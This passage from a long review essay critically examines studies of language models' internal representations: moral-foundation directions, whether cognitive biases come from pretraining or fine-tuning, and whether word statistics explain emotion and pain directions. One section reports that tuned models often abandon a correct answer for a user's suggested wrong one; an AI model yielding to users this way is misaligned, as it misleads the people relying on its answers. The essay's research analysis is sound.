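Reblitz-Richardson next asked whether the model represents a conflict between two foundations as a combination of them. Claude wrote 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one for care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The study trained a probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from neutral sentences, and measured how much of the resulting direction lay in the plane of the two foundation directions:

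S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if the two foundations fully account for the dilemma direction and 0 if they contribute nothing. Averaged over layers, S was .091 for a dilemma's own two foundations and .039 for pairs of foundations the dilemma did not involve. At each dilemma's best layer, the averages were .118 and .044. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions than those that did not (.273 against .196 at layer 13).

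The foundations contribute to how the model represents dilemmas, but about 90 percent of each direction comes from something else. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder encodes moral tension, but the study provides no evidence for that because it did not compare the dilemmas with stories that involve two foundations without a conflict. The remainder probably also reflects style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the sentences used for the single foundations were plain statements.

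### The predicted groups do not appear

If the model grouped the foundations as the theory predicts, the directions for foundations in the same group would be more similar than those for foundations in different groups. The table gives the cosine similarities at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, with liberty counted as an individualizing foundation.

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
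| Fairness | .26 | | | | |
| Liberty | .22 | .24 | | | |
| Loyalty | .25 | .29 | .32 | | |
| Authority | .19 | .29 | .32 | .33 | |
| Sanctity | .23 | .20 | .25 | .24 | .30 |

The six similarities within the two groups average .265, and the nine between groups average .260. Reblitz-Richardson's permutation test ranks this difference among those for all ten ways of dividing the foundations into two groups of three, so its p-value can't be lower than .10, which is above the usual threshold of .05.

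The p-values in this model ranged from .40 to .80 across layers, so the predicted division never ranked above fourth among the ten divisions. In the larger model, it never ranked above third. A small grouping effect is still possible, but a strong one should have put the predicted division at or near the top.

Yu and colleagues compared five foundations in 14 models and also failed to find the groups. They built a direction for each pair of foundations and measured how well it separated the corresponding Reddit posts (W̃). Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, with W̃ from .06 to .27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, contrary to the theory. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, W̃ was .82 for sanctity and authority but .07 for loyalty and authority.

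The two studies agree more than their different methods would suggest. In OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority are also the most similar pair at layer 7, and fairness is again closer to authority than to care. Care and sanctity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations. Reblitz-Richardson highlights that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But their similarity to each other is below average at layers 7 and 15, so at those layers they seem to have little in common except their distance from the other foundations.

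These results weaken the claim that models contain five distinct foundations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no model in their study separates loyalty and authority well. They suggest that training rewards compliance and so brings fairness, loyalty and authority together. But base models show the same pattern, so post-training can't be the main reason.

The absence of the groups may be only weak evidence against the theory, because the human evidence for them comes largely from differences between people. People who care a lot about authority tend also to care about sanctity. But texts about authority and sanctity can be very different, since one may concern a disobedient employee and the other a sexual taboo. A closer test would have a base model continue texts by many different people and check whether the continuations that show more concern for authority also show more concern for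 sanctity.

### What the labels contribute

Both studies chose the theory's categories before looking inside the models. Yu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini what each foundation means and what to leave out. For vignettes about emotional harm, the prompt excluded authority roles and conflicts between groups. Since these are the usual subjects of authority and loyalty vignettes, a model could tell the types apart by whether a boss or a team appears. The Reddit posts are a better test because people wrote them for other purposes, but the annotators still sorted them by the theory's categories, and the researchers kept only posts with a single, confident label.

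Under these conditions, some separation is almost guaranteed. A capable model would probably also separate texts about theft, fraud and assault, and nobody would conclude from this that the mind has a foundation for each. Evidence for the theory would have to show that its categories fit the model's activations better than a rival set does. Reblitz-Richardson mentions one rival set, the seven domains of morality-as-cooperation, but neither study tested it.

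Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the foundations emerge without labels by clustering OLMo-2 7B's activations for only the moral sentences. The study compared the clusters with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The best layer scored .03. Clustering follows the largest differences among sentences, which may be in subject or wording and unrelated to the foundations. A probe can find a much smaller difference because it is trained with labels.

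Reblitz-Richardson attributes the failure to clustering picking up the moral component that all the sentences share. This seems unlikely, since a component shared by every sentence can't divide them into groups. The result suggests that base models contain enough information to apply the theory's categories but do not organize moral text mainly by them.

The directions may also depend heavily on the sentences used to extract them. When Reblitz-Richardson extracted new directions from 30 of the original published vignettes, the old and new directions for the same foundation had similarities of only .07 to .21. With five vignettes per foundation, much of the disagreement could be noise. But a general moral component could produce similarities this low, and Reblitz-Richardson does not report whether each direction matched its counterpart better than it matched the other foundations' directions.

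### Whether the shared component is emotional charge

The component that the six moral directions share may not be moral, because sentences about cruelty, betrayal and degradation are also more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson recognizes this and proposes a control that uses emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral versions, but did not run it. The study's non-moral directions include one for sentiment, but the study reports its similarity to directions such as tense and number, not to the moral ones, so it cannot replace the control.

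Yu and colleagues checked the emotional tone of their vignettes with a program that scores individual words. Loyalty vignettes scored slightly positive (+.21), authority vignettes slightly negative (−.19), and the other categories, including the breaches of convention, near zero. This makes it unlikely that the directions merely detect negative words. They could still detect emotional charge, since a vignette can describe something upsetting in neutral language.

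The shared component could also be perceived harm. Schein and Gray argue that all moral violations involve perceived harm, so their theory predicts a shared component. In OLMo-2 1B, the care direction is the least similar to the others, although one might expect it to be the most similar because care is the foundation most directly about harm. This is only slight evidence against their theory, since their notion of harm also includes damage to souls and social orders, which the care sentences would not capture.

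Separating harm from emotion requires sentences in which the two vary independently. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes perceived harm from gut feelings and from appraisals such as how disgusting something is. A child's death from illness is very upsetting but involves no wrongdoer, while a minor fraud is wrong but hardly upsetting. If the shared component responded to the illness but not the fraud, it would be emotional charge, whereas the opposite pattern would suggest something closer to a representation of wrongdoing. In that second case, researchers could then test whether the component still appears for violations in which readers see no victim.

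## Cognitive biases: separating pretraining from fine-tuning

Many researchers assume that language models pick up cognitive biases from people. As Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) explain in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, people's biases affect what they write, so a model trained on their writing can inherit them. If so, base models should already be biased, but this has been hard to confirm because biases show up in answers to questions, which base models often don't answer sensibly.

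### Scoring a bias

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) takes most of its questions from a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues. In one question about anchoring, a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company has to decide how much testing equipment to devote to a new protocol. In both the control and treatment versions, the model chooses an allocation from the same 11 options, which run from 0 to 100 percent. Before this choice, the treatment version includes the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?", which the control version omits.

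In simplified form, the score is

m = k · (a_control − a_treatment) / max(a_control, a_treatment)

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction expected of people. A high anchor should raise the answer, so k is −1. If a model answers 50 percent in the control version and 70 percent in the treatment version, its score is −1 × (50 − 70) / 70 ≈ .29. If it answers 50 percent both times, its score is 0.

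The formula can mislead in two ways. First, it divides by the larger answer, so a shift from 10 to 30 scores .67, while a shift from 0 to 10 scores 1, the maximum. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, divides by the width of the scale instead, so any 20-point shift scores .20. Second, a model that would allocate 90 percent without the anchor and 80 percent with it has moved toward 74, but scores −.11 when k is −1.

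Whether the anchor is irrelevant is also debatable, since a manager might reasonably take the mention of 74 percent as a hint about what is normal. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates irrelevant anchors from informative ones by presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator, which clearly should be ignored, or as a figure from a reliable source.

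For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share of treatment questions where the model picks a "target" option, minus the same share for control questions. A model that picks the target 90 percent of the time in the treatment version and 70 percent in the control version scores .20.

### The evidence that pointed to fine-tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, used this second kind of score for three biases.

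The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The control question offers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 or a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both questions, but many people switch to the $3,000 option when it becomes certain.

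In the decoy effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that original option, the target, more popular. The researchers scored the effect separately for cheaper and more expensive targets.

In belief bias, people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" seems valid but is not. The "belief valid" score measures how much more often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions than valid ones about made-up things such as "zint" and "thade". The "belief invalid" score measures how much more often the model rejects invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than invalid ones about made-up things.

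The table shows each base model's score followed by that of a tuned version.

| Bias | GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B to Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | .00 to .67 | .09 to .17 | .03 to .29 |
| Belief valid | .00 to .21 | −.03 to .50 | .01 to .26 |
| Belief invalid | .04 to .65 | .03 to .39 | .05 to .31 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −.17 to .08 | −.15 to .20 | −.05 to −.03 |
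| Decoy, expensive target | −.15 to −.02 | .02 to −.18 | .03 to .24 |

The score rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although a few increases were not statistically significant. The natural conclusion was that fine-tuning creates or strengthens these biases. Among the GPT models, the versions that reasoned more accurately about the arguments were also more biased.

The base models were at a disadvantage, however. The researchers read a tuned model's choice from the text it wrote, but base models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities those models assigned to the possible answers. GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When the researchers put a few unrelated questions and answers before each problem, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty score rose from .03 to .31, about the level of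 the tuned version without examples. Base Mistral had apparently needed only to see the format to show this bias, but the other base models' scores stayed low.

### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show how much of the result depends on the base model and how much on the tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues (2025) therefore swapped the instruction data of two models, Google's T5-11B and OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, producing twelve tuned models. To save computing power, they updated only a limited set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples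 to 350,000.

They then scored every model on the benchmark's 30 biases, plus the certainty effect and belief valid. Each model's 32 scores form a "bias vector". If the tuning data determines the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar vectors, and if the base model determines them, models with the same base should.

One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a model's average distance is a from the others in its group and b from the models in the other group, its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when models are about as far from their own group as from the other. The table also gives the average distances within and between groups.

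| Grouping | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | .028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | .104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping by base model was significantly better than shuffled labels, but grouping by instruction data was not. When the vector had a separate score for each scenario, both groupings were significantly better, though grouping by base model still scored higher (.066 against .034). In belief valid, for example, OLMo averaged −.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −.23 after Flan, while T5 averaged .08 and .10.

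The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Models with the same base were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4 percent for models with the same instruction data. This supports a larger role for pretraining than for instruction data, but a silhouette score of .104 is low, so even models with the same base clustered only weakly.

Correlations between the published average scores show a similar pattern. Across the 32 biases, the two versions of OLMo correlate at about .49 and the two versions of T5 at .33. The two models tuned on Tulu-2 correlate at .37 and the two tuned on Flan at .21. The pairs that share neither a base model nor a tuning dataset correlate at .28 and .23. Sharing a base model therefore makes the biases more alike, but much of the variation has other causes.

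Chance also affects bias scores. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −.53, −.44 and .27 for status quo bias, although they differed only in the random seed. Averaging over seeds helps, but the averages correlated at only .49 (OLMo) and .59 (T5) with the scores of the original, fully tuned models. For example, the original Flan-T5 scored .90 for in-group bias, while the researchers' three copies scored −.04, −.08 and .67. A bias score from a single fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about either its base model or its fine-tuning data.

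OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, and T5 learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token. Any of these differences could make the vectors group by base model.

The researchers also tested a more similar pair of models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, using six versions that other groups had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Grouping the versions by base model gave a silhouette score of .096, compared with .014 when grouped by instruction data. But with only six models, a permutation test could not have given a p-value below .10, so the result agrees with the main experiment but doesn't add much certainty.

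### Latent bias, or a base model that can't answer

Both base models scored near zero on belief invalid and belief valid, which is hard to reconcile with the biases coming from pretraining. On belief invalid, OLMo went from .00 to .53 after its original tuning, and T5 went from .03 to .39. On belief valid, tuning took OLMo from .04 to −.32 and T5 from −.03 to .50.

Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latent bias, a pattern of behavior that a model acquires during pretraining, from observed bias, the extent to which that pattern shows in its answers. On this view, OLMo and T5 already differ in latent bias before tuning, and tuning makes the difference visible by teaching the models to answer questions.

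This is possible, but the study assumes that latent bias exists and does not measure it separately. The clusters contain only tuned models, so they show that the base model affects a tuned model's biases, but not that those biases resemble the base's own. Two bases could respond differently to the same training for reasons other than latent bias. For instance, one might follow arguments better or have a stronger preference for the first option. A more direct test would score both base models on all 32 biases and check whether even faint scores predict which biases later become strong.

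A simpler explanation for the near-zero scores is that these base models could not do the tasks. On MMLU, a test of knowledge with four options per question, base OLMo scored 28.6 percent and base T5 scored 23.0 percent, while guessing would give 25 percent. After their original tuning, they scored 47 and 55 percent. A model that answers "valid" for every argument will score zero on both belief biases, because its answers are the same in the treatment and the control. A model can therefore score zero because the biasing element doesn't affect its answers, or because nothing in the question does.

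Other base models have the same problem. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that base Llama 3 8B chose its moves in simple games mainly by the order in which the prompt listed them. Fine-tuning weakened this order effect, but the model also began to respond to a preference stated in the prompt. This new sensitivity suggests that tuning did more than make the model better at the task.

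The two explanations also predict different effects from adding examples to the prompt. If the base models are only unfamiliar with the format, a few examples should reveal the bias, as they did for base Mistral and the certainty effect. If the models can't compare gambles or follow an argument, examples won't help much. The low scores of the other base models in the 2023 study fit the second explanation better, but they fit equally well with those models having no such bias.

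### Base models that know the answer

One way around the problem is to use only questions that the model answers correctly without a misleading cue. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, using base and tuned versions of five models. They added a misleading cue to each question, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer", an irrelevant fact or a set of wrongly answered examples, and counted how often the model switched from the correct answer to the one the cue suggested.

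In four of the five families, the base model did this 0.2 to 3.9 percent as many times as the tuned version. These are raw counts, so they partly reflect how many questions each model got right at first. For OLMo 2, there is also a rate among questions the model had answered correctly, which avoids this problem. It rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after training on example responses, the first stage of post-training.

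They also looked for something like a latent bias by training probes on each base model's activations to predict which prompts would mislead its tuned version. The probes could succeed by detecting harder questions, so they ran the same probes on versions of the prompts without the cue. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cue improved prediction by only .01 to .09 in the same four families. The improvement was largest for explicit suggestions from the user, averaging .17.

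This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning can create a bias rather than only reveal one. But giving in to a user's suggestion is closer to flattery than to misjudging odds, and people who train assistants have a reason to reward attention to what users say. So the result might not extend to the certainty effect or framing.

The fifth model, base Qwen 2.5 7B, gave in 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680 for its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this might explain the exception, but they could not test it. If they are right, the model learned a tendency of tuned assistants during pretraining, but not from human writing.

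Optimism is another case in which base models are not neutral. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model that gives 70 percent for success and 45 percent for failure scores +15, which the paper counts as optimism. Base models' average scores ranged from −33.7 to +16.1. Tuning lowered the score in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

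However, a model that answers 40 percent to every question scores −20 without being pessimistic. Some of the base models' scores may reflect a similar habit of favoring certain numbers. Two of the base Llama models also gave a usable answer only about 60 percent of the time. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the direction of the change to each company's tuning methods, but each family, Qwen and Llama, also has its own pretraining recipe. Separating the effects of tuning from those of pretraining would require a swap like the one between OLMo and T5.

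Another approach would be to follow a bias through training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) does this with up to 122 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it measures social stereotypes. The same design would work for anchoring or framing.

### Which human biases newer models still show

Anchoring has persisted in newer models more than the other well-known human biases. Kraishan tested seven post-trained models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, most released in 2025, on six biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The table compares their average scores with those of the older OLMo and Flan-T5 from the 2025 study. The two studies normalize scores differently, so the signs are more comparable than the sizes.

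| Bias | OLMo-7B, tuned | Flan-T5 | Seven newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | .06 | .33 | .16 |
| Framing | .35 | .44 | −.34 |
| Loss aversion | −.02 | −.04 | −.59 |
| Confirmation bias | −.02 | .03 | −.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | −.01 | .08 | −.07 |
| Availability | .14 | .03 | −.04 |

All seven newer models showed anchoring, and all seven showed a framing effect in the opposite direction from people's. Because Kraishan used only five questions per bias, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. Letting the models reason for longer before answering did not reduce any of the biases. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found strong anchoring when frontier models negotiated prices with copies of themselves.

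Other errors have become rare. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Cho and Koshiyama found the fallacy in 0 to 10 percent of cases in five recent models. Jhang reports that a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues found a rate of 18.8 percent for GPT-5 and 58.5 percent for people.

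When Zhang and Ma had recent models answer as particular survey respondents, the models reproduced the respondents' error, rating the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. Models that rarely make this error themselves therefore seem to retain knowledge of how people make it.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offer a way to organize such results. They separate errors of belief, such as misjudging a probability, from preferences that violate standard economic theory. Among the models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, larger and newer ones made fewer errors of belief but had more human-like preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

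Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback explains models' human-like preferences, and that more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Kraishan's results fit this only partly. Anchoring persists even though it distorts estimates, which are a kind of belief, and framing has reversed even though it concerns preferences.

### Errors with no human counterpart

A model can be irrational in ways people are not, so Bini and colleagues sort answers into rational, human-like, and neither. In one of their problems, people who have just received $1,000 choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. Most take the sure $500. Other people start with $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most gamble, although the final amounts are the same in both problems. A model that gambled in the first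 problem and took the sure loss in the second would be just as inconsistent, but it could hardly have learned this by copying the usual human pattern.

A score below zero means different things for different biases. A model with a reversed framing effect still shows a framing effect, because it responds to wording that should not matter. A negative score for loss aversion, however, might reflect good reasoning, because Kraishan points out that a model that always chose the higher expected value would also produce one.

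The decoy experiments produced a clearer case of non-human error. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive of two products nearly every time. When offered a decoy that cost even more, it sometimes switched to the decoy, which was worse than the target in every respect. A simple rule of choosing the highest price explains this better than anything known about human choice. GPT-3's tendency to choose the last option is similar.

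The tendency to favor the first item in a list is harder to classify. People have it, and so do many models. When Sumita and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of answers in both orders, it picked whichever came first in 20 percent of pairs and whichever came second in 4 percent. This resembles the human habit, but it may have a different cause, such as how the model's training data arranged the options.

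The same caution applies to anchoring. In ordinary text, a question that mentions 74 percent is probably followed more often by a number near 74 than by one near 10. A model that learned this regularity would show anchoring even if nobody who wrote the text had ever been swayed by an irrelevant number. The anchoring would then come from pretraining on human writing without being an inherited human error.

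To show that a model learned a bias from people, a researcher needs more than a positive score on a test of that bias. The size of the effect should vary across questions as it does in people, and checking this requires data on human choices, such as the Psych-201 collection. Simple rules, such as favoring a certain position, price or number, should not predict the model's answers as well as the human pattern does. The bias should also appear in a base model that has been shown to be capable of the task, preferably at a checkpoint before any instruction data enters its training.

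## Checking whether word statistics explain the result

Anchoring, emotions, traits and moral concerns in a model might all come from simple regularities in text. Skeptics say that a model "only mirrors the corpus", and some researchers report nearly the same thing as a finding. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure can emerge from "the statistical regularities of language alone", and Reblitz-Richardson writes that the moral geometry in the OLMo models reflects corpus statistics. In a loose sense this is true of everything a model learns in pretraining if it is trained only on text, so the claim has to be more specific to be worth testing.

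### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a model "only mirrors the corpus" can mean that fixed word vectors already contain the structure. A static embedding gives "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". If averages of such vectors reproduce a finding, the finding doesn't show that the model does more with a text than look up its words.

If fixed word vectors don't reproduce a structure found in a language model, word statistics may still be its cause, but the model has to compute the structure from context. For example, a model can learn from text statistics that people who are "not happy" behave differently from people who are happy. A fixed vector for "happy" can't capture this difference because it is the same in both cases.

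The result can also mean that the model was trained on descriptions of the psychological theory. Textbooks, questionnaires and tables of word ratings are all online, so a model might arrange emotions in a circle because its training text describes Russell's circle.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors contain the structure | Averaged word vectors match the human data as well as the model does | The model responds to differences in meaning when the words stay nearly the same |
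| Word statistics cause it, through context | Editing the training text changes the structure in the predicted way | The structure stays the same after such edits |
| The model has read the theory | The structure weakens when documents about the theory are removed from training | The structure departs from the theory, or appears in models too simple to use an explanation of it |

Some earlier results count against the idea that models organize their activations by theories described in their training text. Explanations of Moral Foundations Theory group care with fairness, but the models' moral directions do not form the predicted groups. Descriptions of the Big Five always include neuroticism, but none of Cutler and Condon's 18 models recovered it. This evidence is limited, because a model could have learned a theory well enough to answer a questionnaire without using it to organize its activations.

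If static word vectors reproduce a psychological structure, it is more likely that the structure comes from ordinary writing and not from psychology texts. The vectors summarize how people use "joyful" or "afraid" across billions of words, and psychology texts supply very few of those uses. The same result also weakens claims about what a model computes more than any other result does.

### How co-occurrence can produce a circle

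Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counting neighboring words can produce a shape. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word on its own. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The association between them is

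M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

Two words that appear together twice as often as expected have an association of 1 / 1.5 = .67. Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate these associations.

Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, .5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite season. The average association is .5, and subtracting it leaves .5, 0 and −.5. These are the dot products of four points evenly spaced around a circle, where neighbors are at right angles and opposite seasons point in opposite directions. The vectors therefore form a cycle even though the counts only measure associations between pairs of seasons.

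Karkada and colleagues prove that if the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the two main components of the months' vectors are a cosine and a sine of the date, which together trace a circle. Further components repeat more often per year and have smaller amplitudes. They found the predicted shape in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. Historical years, which do not repeat in a cycle, form an open curve.

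The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. When Karkada and colleagues removed all month-month co-occurrences from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The calendar can be reconstructed from the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which shows the reverse.

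Karkada and colleagues showed this for time and place but didn't test emotions or traits, so applying it to those is an extrapolation. Emotions also don't fit the calendar model well. If points are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine and sine components should explain equal shares of the variance, but in base Gemma 2 27B the first emotion component explains about twice as much as the second. Emotion words may be unevenly spread around the circle, or a map may be a better comparison. Karkada and colleagues also modeled U.S. states, assuming that how strongly two states are associated depends on the distance between them in two dimensions, and their predictions agreed well with the language models. To test the idea for emotions, a researcher could count how often pairs of emotion words occur together and check whether the counts depend on the distance between the words in human ratings.

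The experiment with the months also suggests a problem for emotion studies. A writer told not to use the word "grief" can still use words that tend to appear near it, such as "funeral", "photograph" and "empty chair".

### Recognizing emotions with averaged word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested how much this remaining vocabulary can explain. The study used the published GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText word vectors, which represent each word with 300 numbers. A text's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so word order has no effect.

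Barenholtz used 709 stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote from Sofroniew and colleagues' prompt, which bans the emotion's name and its synonyms. The stories covered 12 emotions and up to 100 topics. Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion with the usual difference of means, removed the main components of neutral dialogues, and tested the directions on 188 stories about topics not used to build them.

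The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random story about an emotion scores higher on that emotion's direction than a random story about another emotion. Chance performance is an AUC of .5. The study also assigned each story to the emotion with the highest score. Random guessing would be right 8 percent of the time. For comparison, the study built a second set of directions from the vectors for the emotion words alone.

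| Word vectors | AUC, directions from stories | Accuracy | AUC, directions from emotion words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .84 | 42% | .75 | 28% |
| Word2Vec | .87 | 48% | .78 | 33% |
| fastText | .88 | 51% | .80 | 31% |

So a method that ignores word order picks the right emotion about five to six times as often as random guessing would, even though the stories never name it. The vector for the emotion's name already provides much of this ability. Sofroniew and colleagues had banned naming the emotions so that their directions would reflect concepts rather than words. But averaged word vectors pass the same test, so passing it can't show that a model represents anything more abstract than vocabulary.

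Because Qwen wrote these stories to satisfy the ban, Barenholtz also tested ordinary Reddit comments that people had labeled from a set of 27 emotions. The average AUC was .79 to .82, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form lowered it by only about .01.

The study ran no language model on these stories, so the emotion test does not show how much better one would do. The test also covered only 12 emotions, and it measured whether the vectors distinguish the emotions, not whether the vectors arrange them by valence and arousal.

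The papers introducing Word2Vec and GloVe date from 2013 and 2014, well before chatbot text became common on the web. Any emotional structure in the published vectors therefore comes from human writing, which is an advantage over any recent language model.

### Separating pain from fear and excitement

For pain, word statistics can be compared with scores from language models. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted their pain direction from 25 models using short descriptions such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Their main set has 100 sentences about physical, psychological and other pain, and 100 controls about fear, negative emotions, painless sensations and similar topics. A second set follows stricter templates. Barenholtz reran the analysis on the same sentences with averaged word vectors.

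| AUC for separating pain from | Keyword counts | Word vectors | 25 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, main set | .73 | .85–.88 | .91–1.00 |
| Controls, templated set | .67 | .77–.80 | .85–.94 |
| Everyday statements | not tested | .82–.88 | separated in every model |
| Intense positive experiences | not tested | .66–.71 | separated in every model |

An independent review used the keyword scores to argue that the separation was not lexical. This conclusion was premature, because word vectors score about halfway between keywords and the language models. The language models still score higher than the word vectors on both sets, but taking their scores from the best of many layers favors them somewhat.

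Word vectors and language models differ most clearly on intense positive experiences. Word vectors only weakly distinguish pain from intense excitement. Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separate the two, but they do not give the values. Telling an agonizing experience from a thrilling one may require more information about how the words combine.

Another argument for a specific pain direction was its low cosine similarity with the fear direction, but that similarity depends on which controls are subtracted. In the language models, it was .12 when Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted an average of controls that included fear, which lowers the similarity. It rose to .58 when they subtracted neutral sentences instead. The word vectors show the same pattern, so neither figure is evidence of something that only a language model represents. But when a shared set of controls was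 subtracted, the pain direction was more similar to sadness in the language models (.38) than in the word vectors (.10 to .19).

### What the comparison can and cannot show

Word vectors set a lower bound on what word statistics can explain, because averaging them loses word order and mixes every sense of a word. Barenholtz found that a better summary of the same statistics explained more in geography. When linear probes predicted the coordinates of places, averaged Wikipedia word vectors explained 61 to 66 percent of the variance, compared with about 90 percent for Llama-2-7B. Giving each place its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to its Wikipedia article, raised the word-vector figure to 79 percent. Much of the model's advantage over averaged words therefore came from identifying which place a name refers to. Part of its advantage on pain might have a similarly simple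 source.

Each side has advantages in this comparison. Language models learn from far more text and have thousands of numbers per token instead of 300. But the place vectors came with each place already identified, while a language model has to work out the place from its name. A gap between the two scores therefore can't be attributed to context alone.

Barenholtz states that the comparison does not cover causal and behavioral findings. Word vectors do not write text or make choices, so they have no behavior to steer. Finding an emotion direction in them shows that successful decoding can't substitute for evidence that steering along such a direction changes Claude's preferences, but it does not weaken that evidence.

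### Gemma's emotion geometry before the first layer

Recognizing emotions is different from arranging them as people do. Hollowell tested the arrangement using Gemma's own embedding table, which gives each token a fixed vector before the first layer runs. Unlike GloVe's vectors, these are learned by training the whole language model, which shapes them to be useful to the later layers.

Hollowell averaged the starting vectors of the tokens in all 205,200 stories, again from the 50th token onward, then built and cleaned the 171 emotion directions in the usual way. This gives the following comparison for base Gemma 2 27B.

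| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence | .48 | .72 |
| Second component and human arousal | .18 | .67 |
| Variance on first and second components | 23.1%, 14.5% | 26.7%, 13.4% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | .960 | .987 |
| Agreement with layer 31's similarity table | .882 | 1.000 |

Much of the geometry is already present in Gemma's embedding table, before the model processes any text. The variance shares, which are very similar in Claude and Gemma at two-thirds depth, are already close to their final values in the embedding table. The emotion families from the table agree with those from layer 31 about as well as the two least similar groupings at layer 31 agree with each other.

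In a later study, Hollowell repeated the test in all six Gemma 2 models, base and post-trained. In the embedding tables, valence correlations were .48 to .51, and arousal correlations were .12 to .18 and not significant in any model. At two-thirds depth, valence correlations were .71 to .78 and arousal correlations were .36 to .67. The valence correlation rose by .21 to .29 in every model, but the six results are not independent, because Hollowell tested all the models with the same stories and scored them against the same 45 rated emotions.

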